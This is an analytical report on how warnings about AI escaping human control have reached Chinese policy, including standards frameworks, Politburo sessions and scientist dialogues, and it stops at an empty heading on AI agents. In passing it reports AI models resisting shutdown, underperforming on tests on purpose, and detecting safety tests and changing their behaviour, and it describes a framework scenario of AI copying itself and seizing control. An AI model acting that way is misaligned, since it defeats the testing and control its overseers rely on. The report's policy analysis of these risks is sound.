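Xi's demand that AI stay "under human control" predates his 2023 Initiative. In September 2021, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued six ethical norms for AI, one of which included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xue Lan, a technology policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chaired the committee. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, traced the phrase from this committee to the Initiative, which in his view gave it the top leadership's endorsement.

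This is the best case of experts' wording reaching China's leaders, since the two phrases are nearly identical and the committee already belonged to the government. Sheehan doesn't identify who drafted the Initiative, so nobody has shown that a particular official took the sentence from the norms. The committee wrote the norms before ChatGPT existed and two years before Chinese and Western scientists issued their first joint warnings, so those warnings can't be the source. The phrase may owe something to ideas from abroad, but it entered government language through a Chinese committee.

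### The scientists and a former diplomat

According to Sheehan, academics have more say in policy in China than in the United States, where company executives often dominate the debate. They fill the government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them on new rules. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, place Tsinghua at the centre of this network. They note that university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research in line with national goals. So the scientists have access partly because they work inside the system, and they probably can't stray far from its priorities.

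Xue has the closest ties to policy. He advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and he co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Zeng Yi sits on the committee that wrote the 2021 norms, and he runs a Beijing institute that appears to test Chinese models for safety.

Andrew Yao has more prestige than either. He spent thirty years at American universities before returning to China in 2004, and Xi has praised his work in a public letter. At WAIC in 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". Zhang Ya-Qin, the former Baidu president, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research and works mostly through international forums. He and Yao were senior advisers to the 2024 scientific report on advanced AI that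 the British government commissioned.

Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, not a scientist. She now heads a Tsinghua centre for international security, where she has long held talks on AI with American think tanks. In 2019 she led the drafting of AI principles that included safety and controllability. She is better placed than any of the others to explain the scientists' concern in terms diplomats use.

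A scientist and a Chinese official gave similar warnings at a UN Security Council meeting in July 2023. Zeng said that AI could cause human extinction. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said the world must stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and make sure that people can "press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI's compilation. Chinese diplomats therefore knew the argument about keeping control of AI some months before China joined the Bletchley Declaration. But the two speeches don't show that Zhang got the idea from Zeng. MIRI also chose its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they aren't a representative sample of what Chinese officials say.

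### Lectures to the Politburo

The Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, holds study sessions at which an expert gives a briefing and Xi speaks. A scientist who lectures there reaches all 24 at once, but the lectures are not public. The Politburo has devoted two sessions to AI, seven years apart.

Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, led the Politburo's first study session on AI in 2018. Three years later he co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He and his co-authors argued that such a system might improve itself repeatedly until it far surpassed human intelligence, and that without countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Because the paper came after the lecture, it doesn't show that the Politburo heard this argument in 2018. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2024, Gao described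 artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility.

Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the second lecture, in April 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* calls such sessions important signals of the leadership's priorities. In the official summary, the leadership warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The quoted phrase appears again in the Action Plan three months later, and Xi asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in his 2026 speech. The summary records the leadership's position, which Zheng may or may not have suggested.

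Zheng had not spoken publicly about the dangers of advanced AI before that spring. At WAIC in July 2025 he said that AI was beginning to improve itself and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control" (translated in Concordia AI's *Special Edition*). In September 2026 TC260, a government standards committee, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. In a very similar sentence, the preface describes AI as showing "recursive self-improvement" and raises the question of whether its development "may exceed human anticipation and control".

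Both passages go from self-improvement to the same two worries, that people will fail to predict AI and fail to control it, so Zheng's speech may have been the source. But by late 2026, AI that improves AI was a common subject among researchers everywhere, and the drafters could have taken the idea from many places.

### Committees that write standards

TC260, the committee behind the framework, drafts technical standards for AI and cybersecurity under the CAC. Experts help write the framework, a state document, so they don't have to persuade an official to adopt their wording. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the 2025 edition's acknowledgements list leading technical institutes, universities and research laboratories, along with Alibaba and Huawei. The CAC also guided the 2026 edition. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the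 Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC data centre among the bodies that worked on it.

Safety research clearly influenced the 2026 text. According to MIRI, the text lists deception by AI models as a risk and discusses industry reports of models resisting shutdown or deliberately doing badly in tests. These specific findings come from the technical literature, not from general talk of "controllable" AI. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, had already written that the 2025 edition brought existential risks from AI into policy considerations.

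But the framework is guidance, and the same committees have been slower to put such risks into formal standards. Experts can evidently get a danger described in an official document more easily than they can get a rule against it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that China's first national standards on AI security covered current harms but not emerging frontier risks. TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety and published a 90-page study of autonomous agents, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

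### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings so far, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Each produced a joint statement. Xue signed several of them. Peng Zhang of Zhipu signed in Beijing, and Fu Ying and a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun signed in Shanghai.

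It is harder to find out which officials received the results. Neither of Tsinghua's two accounts of the London meeting names one. The closest documented contact came in July 2025, around the time of the Shanghai meeting, when Yao and Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The official account of their conversation doesn't mention the scientists' statement. Given their positions, Xue and Fu could also have passed the statements on privately, but that would leave little public record.

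The statements themselves can be compared with what officials wrote or said.

| Dialogue | What the scientists wanted | Nearest official wording |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Governments and companies pay for AI safety as "a global public good" | Li Qiang in 2025: AI itself should be an international public good |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that AI development should not cross | None in China's main diplomatic texts |
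| Venice, September 2024 | An international body, with checks on compliance and penalties | "Widely recognized safety governance framework" in the Action Plan, with no checks or penalties |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Verifiable red lines for systems that may "deceive humans and escape our control" | Xi in 2026: measures against "loss of control", with no red lines |
| London, April 2026 | Testing before release, with delays that a legal compact would require | Xi in 2026: laws, monitoring and prevention of "malicious use" |

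The first row shows how a shared phrase can misleadingly suggest a link between the scientists and the premier. The Oxford statement, which CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces, calls for investment in safety research and wide sharing of the results. Xue then led the drafting of a 2024 Chinese report with "AI Safety as Global Public Goods" in its title. Premier Li Qiang also spoke of a public good the next year, but he meant that poorer countries should have access to AI.

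IDAIS's Venice text, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, suggests that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. Chinese diplomats, who object to "unilateral coercive measures" in trade, have not taken up the idea.

In one case, the state's experts made a similar proposal before the scientists did. The London statement, printed in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), recommends that developers of open-weight models remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. TC260 had proposed excluding sensitive data on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons seven months earlier, in September 2025. The two groups probably drew on the same research.

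The dialogues gave Chinese scientists a regular place to work out shared positions with foreign colleagues. But there is no good evidence that any state document took its wording from the five statements, and the statements' most demanding proposals are missing from China's diplomatic texts.

### Hinton in Shanghai

On 26 July 2025 Hinton addressed WAIC, the state's most prominent AI event. He compared developing AI to keeping "a very cute tiger cub as a pet", according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). He said that to survive, the owner must be sure they can train it not to kill when it grows up. Li Qiang had spoken much more mildly about the risks in his opening speech that day.

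The organisers must have known what Hinton would say, since he had been warning about extinction for two years. Inviting him brought the conference a Nobel laureate and suited Beijing's diplomacy, because President Trump had announced a plan to remove AI regulations only days earlier. But Chinese officials control such events closely, and they would probably not have let him speak if they thought talk of extinction was absurd or harmful. Most likely, they considered his warning respectable and thought they could benefit from being associated with it without adopting it.

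Hinton also met privately with Chen Jining and with Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. According to the official summary of the meeting with Long, Hinton said that AI "poses multiple safety risks and must remain under human control". If he spoke there as he did on stage, someone replaced his warning with China's standard wording. Concordia AI thinks he probably raised loss of control with the officials, but it notes that neither summary names a specific risk. The summaries are therefore poor evidence of what officials heard, which may have included a blunt account of how AI could kill people.

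### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In July 2024, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly urged China to set up its own AI safety institute, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* Britain and the United States had founded such institutes in late 2023 to test advanced models. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become China's institute. In February 2025, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris, a coalition of existing institutions called the China AI Safety and Development Association presented itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. In July 2025, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, confirmed that the government had supported the association.

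The scientists did influence events here, as the body they had asked for existed, with state backing, seven months later. But the government's reasons may have differed from theirs. Singer and colleagues think the leading experts are sincerely worried about catastrophe, but conclude that Beijing probably gave its support mainly to take part in global discussions. China had been left out of the international network of safety institutes, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted the association as a bid for "a seat at the table".

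The association's design fits that reading. When Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website existed only in English. The British institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and now has more than 100 employees. Some of the Chinese association's members test models, but the association itself does not. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes a loose network without a secretariat and suggests that the government had probably not yet decided what it wanted. The association's name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

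The association's launch document is blunter than anything the government has written. It calls for early-warning thresholds for AI that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese version asks only for warnings and doesn't mention thresholds, but it has the same two adjectives (灾难性或生存性), so the strong wording wasn't reserved for foreign readers. Five months later the association, which has state support, ran WAIC's first plenary session on AI safety. The state's Action Plan, issued at the same conference, uses neither of the scientists' adjectives.

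### What researchers can establish

Sheehan, working mainly from public material, compared scientific papers, speeches and government documents. He found that concern about AI safety had grown first among elite scientists and then in policy circles. That order is consistent with scientists influencing officials, but it would also appear if officials had reacted to ChatGPT on their own, a little later than the scientists. Sheehan acknowledged that Beijing also joined the Bletchley Declaration because it feared being shut out of international rule-making.

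Singer and colleagues added dozens of interviews to a survey of hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. Interviews can show who lobbied for an institution and who opposed it, which documents rarely do. But people who lobbied may overstate their own importance, and the interviewees did not include Politburo members. The study also proposed a test of whether top leaders would engage seriously with advanced AI risks at WAIC in July 2025, and whether commitments would follow. Li's speech did not do well on this test. Concordia AI found his main points very similar to those of the previous year. Xi's remark on loss of control came a year later, when Chinese models had also become much more capable, so it is difficult to say whether scientists' warnings or the models' progress prompted it.

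Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that reports on AI safety in China, follows these events more closely than anyone. It also takes part in them. Its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, and its staff helped a state-backed laboratory write a framework for managing severe AI risks. Concordia is very reliable on who said what, but it has some stake in the idea that such work matters.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from autumn 2025, is more sceptical. It argues that academics still debate AI governance intensely but "seem to have limited influence on actual policymaking". This is hard to reconcile with the standards committees, where academics help to write the text, but it is consistent with the difference between the association's launch document and the Action Plan. Experts seem to have most influence on technical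 guidance and least on what leaders commit China to abroad.

### The Chinese sceptics

Many Chinese experts and officials doubt that extinction risk deserves much attention. Some, like Gao in 2024, think the necessary technology is far off. Similarly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, researchers at a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a long report on AI safety that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. The think tank also tested AI coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

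That is a sensible way to spend limited effort, because testers can already measure whether a model will help a hacker, while methods for measuring loss of control are still immature. But the argument depends on a forecast. If AI develops faster than the think tank expected, the low ranking leaves too little time to prepare. TC260, which wrote in 2026 that AI's development was accelerating itself, seems less confident that there is plenty of time.

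Other sceptics put development first. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. China has an ageing population and persistent deflation, and its leaders hope AI will help with both. On this view, slowing down would do definite harm in order to guard against a speculative danger. Public optimism helps their case. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, and 80 percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. However, someone can expect AI to do good on balance and still want precautions against disaster, so this result is weak evidence of how the students regard extinction.

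A sceptic could also argue that extinction talk serves American firms. Leading Western AI executives signed the 2023 extinction statement, but no head of a Chinese developer did. Many Chinese companies compete by releasing open-weight models for free. If fear of catastrophe led governments to restrict such models, American companies that keep theirs closed would gain. In an article on the association's launch, Fu Ying, who supports cooperation on catastrophic risks, disputed Bengio's warning about open models. She conceded that they may be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness helps people find problems.

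Commercial motives don't explain the Chinese scientists' warnings, though it is reasonable to suspect them in the companies' case. In London, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a statement that releasing frontier open-weight models is irreversible, and that the models should be tested first and, where necessary, delayed. Those limits would heavily restrict China's own developers.

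## Loss of control in Party documents and domestic rules

Chinese officials have less to gain from sounding worried when they write for one another than when they address foreign governments. Party decisions and technical guidance should therefore be better evidence of what officials believe than speeches at international conferences. This evidence is still imperfect, because officials publish most of these texts, sometimes with an English translation, and know that foreigners read them.

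The most explicit account of AI escaping human control is in non-binding guidance from TC260, the standards committee under the CAC. The Party's leaders have discussed the risk more briefly and vaguely. When the minister of state security set out the dangers of AI in September 2026, he wrote mostly about threats from China's adversaries.

### What the Party's leaders have put on record

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the direction of reform for years ahead. Its long decision deals with AI risk in half a sentence calling for a system to supervise AI safety (建立人工智能安全监管制度). The clause is in the chapter on national security, in a paragraph on public safety that also covers natural disasters, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. Generative AI comes up separately in the chapter on culture, alongside the management of news and online opinion.

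So the Central Committee treated AI partly as a public hazard, comparable to an epidemic or an industrial accident, and partly as a source of content to manage. Grouping AI with such hazards in the first passage suggests a concern with safety. But the decision does not describe anything that might go wrong, and the clause is in the same sentence as cybersecurity, so *anquan* could mean "security" there as easily as "safety".

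The Politburo's study session of April 2025 produced the warning of "unprecedented" risks that later appeared in the Action Plan. But most of Xi's advice in Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) is about growth. He said China should mobilise resources nationwide, rely on its own technology and put practical applications first. He also told officials to "firmly retain the initiative" in developing and governing AI (translated by Cowhig in *2026*, 2026). Keeping the initiative is a competitive aim, in writing the rules for AI as well as in building the models.

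Zhang Xin (张欣) took up that instruction in a commentary for the state-run Global Times, *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* ("How to keep a firm hold on the initiative in AI governance"). He listed biased algorithms, misuse of data, privacy leaks, deepfakes, job losses, ethical failures "and even" technical loss of control (乃至技术失控). He thought these risks could disrupt the economy and society and might threaten national security and the international order, and he accused some Western countries of making matters worse with technology blockades. He presented loss of control as the most extreme risk, but the worst consequence he named was disorder within and between states.

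Xi was speaking about future technologies in general when he mentioned "loss of control" at the January 2026 study session, a remark Rebecca Arcesati cited in the DigiChina collection. An engineered organism can also get out of control, so the remark doesn't show that he had self-directed AI in mind. The date matters more, because Xi used the term with senior officials six months before he used it in Shanghai. That is evidence against the idea that his speechwriters invented it for foreign guests.

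The Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published its essay on AI the day before the Shanghai speech. Arcesati's account of the essay adds "subjectivity" to the broad idea of human control described earlier. In Chinese political writing, this term usually means a person's standing as the one who acts and decides. Some safety researchers worry about a slow loss of this kind, which they call "gradual disempowerment". Qiushi's main readers are Party officials, who have to learn the positions it sets out, so the essay is decent evidence that the leadership wants them to think about dependence on AI, but weaker evidence that it wants them to think about a sudden catastrophe.

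### One scenario, written twice

TC260 released the first version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* on 9 September 2024 and the second on 15 September 2025. The official English text of the first version lists 26 risks, the last of which is that AI will become "uncontrollable in the future".

Passages quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) show that the second version repeats the scenario with a more alarming beginning.

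| Element | September 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | The "fast development" of AI | Sudden "leaps" in intelligence, beyond what people expect |
| Resources | AI acquires external resources autonomously | The same |
| Self-replication | AI copies itself | The same |
| Self-awareness | AI becomes self-aware | The same |
| Power | AI seeks external power | The same |
| Outcome | AI tries to "seize control from humans" | AI is "vying with humanity for control" |
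| Governing principle | None on loss of control | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| Main countermeasure | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers and "one-click control"; humans keep the final decision |

The outcome probably sounds milder in 2025 because of translation. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, translates the 2024 wording as "competing with humans for control". According to Reuters, the 2024 drafters also said that the scenario could not be ruled out, whereas the official English reads "there is a risk". TC260 was therefore describing a possibility in both years, and did not say how likely it was.

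The "leap" is a substantive change. If AI grows more capable step by step, regulators can watch for early signs of trouble and tighten the rules as they go. A sudden jump might leave them no time, since a model that passed its tests one month could be far more capable the next. Safety researchers have long argued about whether progress will be gradual or abrupt, and the abrupt case worries many of them most. TC260 wrote in the preface that it revised the document because breakthroughs during the year, including strong reasoning models, had been "beyond expectation", and the drafters then allowed for an even bigger surprise.

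Other details are closer to popular fears than to research. A system need not be conscious to be dangerous, and most researchers who worry about loss of control think a capable system only has to pursue the wrong goal. However, testers can check today's models for the ability to acquire resources and to replicate themselves.

### Countermeasures that fit the danger poorly

A table at the end of the 2024 framework matches each risk to technical measures. It lists only one for uncontrollable AI, "high-efficient emergency management and control measures" for AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and other areas that affect public safety or health. TC260 prescribed the same measure against disruption of the "traditional social order". The measure would help if an AI system running a power grid misbehaved, but not if an experimental model copied itself out of a laboratory.

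Another proposal in the 2024 text is more promising. TC260 wanted the authorities to register systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" pass a certain threshold, and to require safety protections from the design stage onwards. These measures would apply to a powerful model before anyone deployed it. But TC260 gave no figure for the threshold, and it offered registration as a general measure against misuse of AI applications.

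The 2025 measures are a better match. Sheehan and Singer found that a new appendix on trustworthy AI lists loss of control first. In it, TC260 calls for human control at critical stages of a system and for aligning AI with human values. The measures also include circuit breakers for "extreme situations". But a circuit breaker works only while people can still reach everything it is meant to shut down. The drafters' scenario includes a system that has copied itself and found outside resources, and they did not explain how one click would stop it.

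TC260 also introduced five grades of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious", according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The grade depends on where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. Including intelligence is sensible because a very capable model could then get a high grade even with few users. But a sudden leap in a system's intelligence would make its existing grade out of date.

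TC260's risk categories also bear on Xi's Shanghai speech. Arcesati took his reference to "inherent" risks (内生) as a clue that he might be worried about flaws in model design. TC260 uses the same word for a category that in 2024 covered opaque reasoning, biased data, unreliable answers and weak protection against attack. It put uncontrollable AI under ethics, among the risks of application. In 2025 it added a third category, derivative risks (衍生), a word Xi's translators rendered as "secondary". Jiang describes the leap scenario alongside these derivative risks, which include job losses, pressure on electricity and water supplies, and emotional dependence on chatbots.

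If Xi was using the committee's vocabulary, his "inherent risks" were mostly ordinary defects, and a machine rebellion would be a "secondary" risk. That possibility makes the two terms weaker evidence than they first appear. His separate sentence about loss of control doesn't depend on how those terms are read.

### "Human survival" on the regulator's website

The strongest language about the 2025 framework is in the commentaries on it. The CAC published one by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, on its website. According to Jiang's report for China Daily, Wang called the new edition a "major leap" in the logic of governance because its central aim had shifted from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. He said it protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

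Hong Yanqing, the Beijing Institute of Technology professor who had noticed that the framework now included existential risks, wrote more specifically that the new principle must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development. The Straits Times attributes nearly the same words to an expert interpretation on the CAC's site, probably Hong's, which also refers to AI "breaking loose".

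These commentaries present humanity as threatened and its survival as at stake, which none of China's main diplomatic texts did between 2023 and 2026. In the terms of securitization theory, they therefore come much closer to a full macrosecuritizing claim. If Beijing used grave language about AI only to impress foreigners, one would expect the diplomatic texts to invoke human survival and the domestic ones to use milder language.

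The commentaries are limited evidence of official views, because scholars signed them and the CAC can publish a professor's opinion without adopting it. Chinese regulators often use such pieces to explain a new document to the people who have to apply it, and the CAC is unlikely to have chosen one it thought absurd, but a commentary carries less weight than a minister's statement. Wang put humanity third, after the state and social order. Hong also told foreign readers, through China Daily, that the framework offers a "China solution" to global AI governance, so some diplomatic motive was present even in this domestic material.

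### Guidance without legal force

Neither framework is a law, regulation or formal standard, so a company that ignores them breaks no rule. In its announcement of the second version, translated by Geopolitechs, the CAC calls it a "technical document" of the committee. Geopolitechs compares the first version to a toolbox from which officials might later take material for more detailed rules. The CAC had been slow to issue new binding rules since its measures on generative AI.

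Sheehan and Singer liken the framework to the voluntary AI risk guidance from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn its version into binding requirements much faster. Some evidence supports this expectation. Four months after the first framework appeared, TC260 released a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and within another nine months some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect. Ten days after the second framework, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks, which could eventually cover loss of control too.

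Deceptive or unlabelled content was one of more than two dozen concerns, yet it was the first to lead to enforceable standards. This may reflect the Party's priorities, since political control of content has driven most of China's binding AI rules. Labelling may also have come first because it is easy. Engineers know how to mark a synthetic image, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a model would try to escape. By May 2026, however, the CAC had included "operational loss of control" in joint guidelines on AI agents.

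The frameworks have no legal force, so they are poor evidence of what Beijing is ready to impose on its companies, but they are better evidence of what it takes seriously. TC260 did write in 2024 that it was implementing Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which gives the project a diplomatic side. But it released the new edition during a domestic cybersecurity week in September 2025, a week before the UN General Assembly met, and China took a different text to the UN, a rather vague plan for spreading AI through other countries' economies. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework mainly addresses Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. If so, the drafters were writing for the people who would have to prepare for loss of control, and had no obvious diplomatic reason to sharpen the passage on it.

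### The state security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence and counter-espionage agency. On 13 September 2026 he published an essay on AI in China Cyberspace, a magazine run by the CAC. It names six principal risks, according to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. The summary in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) goes through them in this order:

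- Hostile forces use generative AI and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict, cheaply and on a large scale. Chen called this a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security".
- AI makes it faster to find flaws in computer systems and write malicious software, which endangers China's critical infrastructure.
- Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to gather state data, trade secrets and personal information. Some Chinese users help them by putting sensitive material into foreign AI products.
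- Some countries restrict access to advanced technology in the name of national security, which holds back innovation and disrupts supply chains.
- AI is developing faster than laws, ethical standards and systems of governance can adapt.
- Algorithms increasingly determine how accurate and effective military strikes are, and could influence who wins a battle.

Chen's essay singled out two American systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Anthropic's Mythos, as a possible danger to China's infrastructure, The Straits Times reported. China Daily left out their names. Chen feared what people could do with these models and gave no sign of expecting the models to act by themselves.

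On the first risk, Chen warned of "public opinion wars" and "cognitive warfare", according to Sizov (Сизов, 2026) in *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian news report on the essay. On the fourth, he added that countries ahead in AI could monopolise industry standards and build closed-source ecosystems.

Nearly all of these risks come from an adversary. They threaten China and, in the first case, the Party's rule. Chen also quoted Xi on the well-being of all humanity, but as an aim for AI development, alongside better schools and health care. In terms of securitization theory, he was making a familiar national claim that AI in hostile hands endangers the political system, and that the state therefore needs stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor risks and give early warning, its own chips and software, and new laws.

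Of the six, only the fifth, on governance, could easily include AI escaping control. China Daily's summary describes it as a problem of regulators who can't keep up, and mentions no rogue system there or anywhere else.

The omission is weak evidence that loss of control is not a settled priority across the Chinese state. Chen was writing for the CAC's own magazine, a year after the CAC raised human survival on its website, and a settled priority would probably have got one of his six headings. But his job is to catch spies and protect the regime, and an intelligence chief in most countries would write about hostile states first. His worry about Mythos is also reasonable, since a model that finds software flaws quickly is dangerous to whoever runs the software.

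### Whose control?

These texts contain an ambiguity that better translation won't remove. When a Chinese official says AI must stay under control, the official may mean that humans must be able to direct it, that the Party must be able to direct what it does to society, or both.

According to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Chinese literature had no established definition of "loss of control" (失控) for AI. The glossary derives two meanings from general usage. Either a thing fails to work according to set rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to operate and manage it. The first meaning covers both a car with faulty brakes and a chatbot that praises a banned book. The second is closer to what AI safety researchers fear.

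TC260 uses the phrase "loss of control" loosely. Its 2024 framework applies it to self-driving cars or diagnostic systems that fail because of misuse or an outside attack. Its 2025 framework applies it to knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which authorities could lose control of, to the benefit of terrorists. Neither case involves AI with aims of its own. Both frameworks also address politics directly. The 2024 framework includes threats to "ideological security", warns that automated accounts could gain "agenda-setting power" online, and counts foreign export restrictions among AI's inherent safety risks.

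Sheehan and Singer describe the fear that AI could escape human, "and therefore the party's", control. An AI system that no human could stop would take power from the Party as well as everyone else. China's leaders have reason to fear that outcome because they want to stay in power, whether or not they care about humanity in general.

In other cases, only one of the two meanings applies. A model that faithfully helps a dissident write a pamphlet is under human control but not the Party's, while one that censors exactly as the Party wishes may still be unsafe in ways its developers haven't noticed. A simple test for each text is whether the danger it describes would remain if the Party had no opponents at home or abroad.

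| Text | Would the danger remain? | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Can't tell; it describes no danger | Neither clearly |
| Politburo session, April 2025 | Can't tell; the risks are "unprecedented" but unnamed | Neither clearly |
| Politburo session, January 2026 | Probably, if Xi meant accidents | Human control, weakly |
| Qiushi essay, July 2026 | Yes; people would still depend on machines | Human control in a wide sense |
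| First framework, September 2024 | Yes for uncontrollable AI; mostly no for ideology and supply chains | Both |
| Second framework, September 2025 | Yes, and preventing it is now a principle | Both, with more weight on human control |
| Commentaries by Wang and Hong | Yes for runaway AI; Wang also mentions national security and social stability | Mainly human control |
| Chen Yixin's essay, September 2026 | Only for the gap between AI and the law | The Party's control and national security |

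The passage on self-replication is the hardest to explain by political motives. Censors, who worry about what a model writes, and counter-espionage officers, who worry about who is using it, have little reason to imagine a system that acquires resources and copies itself. TC260 must have taken that idea from people who study AI, then kept it and made it more urgent in a document meant for Chinese officials and companies.

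The countermeasures are less useful for telling the two readings apart. Registration and monitoring would help against a runaway system, but they would also help officials supervise speech, so Beijing's enthusiasm for monitoring is little evidence of its motive. An off switch could also serve either purpose, by stopping a rogue agent or silencing a popular chatbot during a political crisis.

The Party's fear of rogue AI is easier to believe because the Party would be protecting itself. But a leadership worried about its own power will favor safeguards it operates itself, and may dislike foreign inspectors even when inspection would make everyone safer. Under the shared-threat framing, rival states would have to restrain one another, and nothing in these domestic texts prepares Chinese officials for that.

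The interests of the Party and the public would largely coincide in a disaster like Chernobyl. Weng Chunlu (翁春露, 2025) proposes planning for an AI "Chernobyl" in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance"). Weng was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, and his paper doesn't represent the Party's position. He wants safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems that tolerate failure, because he thinks earlier work treated AI too much like an ordinary social risk. He counts energy use and damage to society as lasting harm, as well as accidents. Chernobyl is a striking comparison to make at that school, because the state's own reactor exploded without any enemy causing it, and the Soviet Communist Party lost much of its people's trust in the aftermath.

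## What China requires of its most capable models

China would sacrifice a good deal by holding back a profitable model or making its developers spend months on safety tests, and a government with no fear of catastrophe would have little reason to do either. Political scientists call such behaviour a costly signal. A government that was only pretending to worry would probably not make such a sacrifice, so this behaviour is better evidence of concern than official statements about loss of control, which require almost none.

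An expensive requirement can have explanations other than concern about disaster, though. Censorship is expensive for Chinese AI companies, and the Party would demand it even if nobody worried about AI escaping control. The strongest evidence of concern would be a requirement that makes sense mainly as a precaution against disaster, such as a rule against releasing a model if testers find that it can help make a pathogen or resist shutdown. The lack of such a rule is weaker evidence that officials are unconcerned, since they may sincerely believe that the danger is still some years away.

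### Before a public launch

A Chinese company has to file a generative AI model with the authorities and pass a content security assessment before it offers the model to the public. Assessors look at what the model produces for users, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computer systems. These requirements apply only to models offered to the public. A company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing it or having it assessed.

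The assessment has a weakness even as a check on content, because a regulator who relies on tests before release has to assume that the model will behave the same way afterwards. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research found Chinese models adjusting their behaviour when they recognised a test.

Some projects also need an ethics review. The government issued trial rules for these reviews in April 2026, and Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* describes an earlier draft. That draft required a second review by experts for three kinds of work: systems that merge people with computers and strongly affect their minds or health, models that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at stake. Experts would repeat this review at least every six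 months. The third category comes closest to covering loss of control, but it depends on how people use a system, so a very capable model with no such use yet might not qualify.

Xiaomeng Lu wrote in the DigiChina collection that China "imposes modest requirements on foundation models", the general-purpose systems that companies build products on. In the same collection, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China predicted that Xi's July speech would lead to more capability testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. Neither writer describes an existing rule that would block a model's launch because it had a dangerous ability.

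Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that the United States allow a model onto its market, whether Chinese or American, only after testing it for cyberattack, bioweapon and loss-of-control risks. If Beijing required similar tests at home, Chinese developers would face a burden that censorship could not explain.

### The guidelines on AI agents

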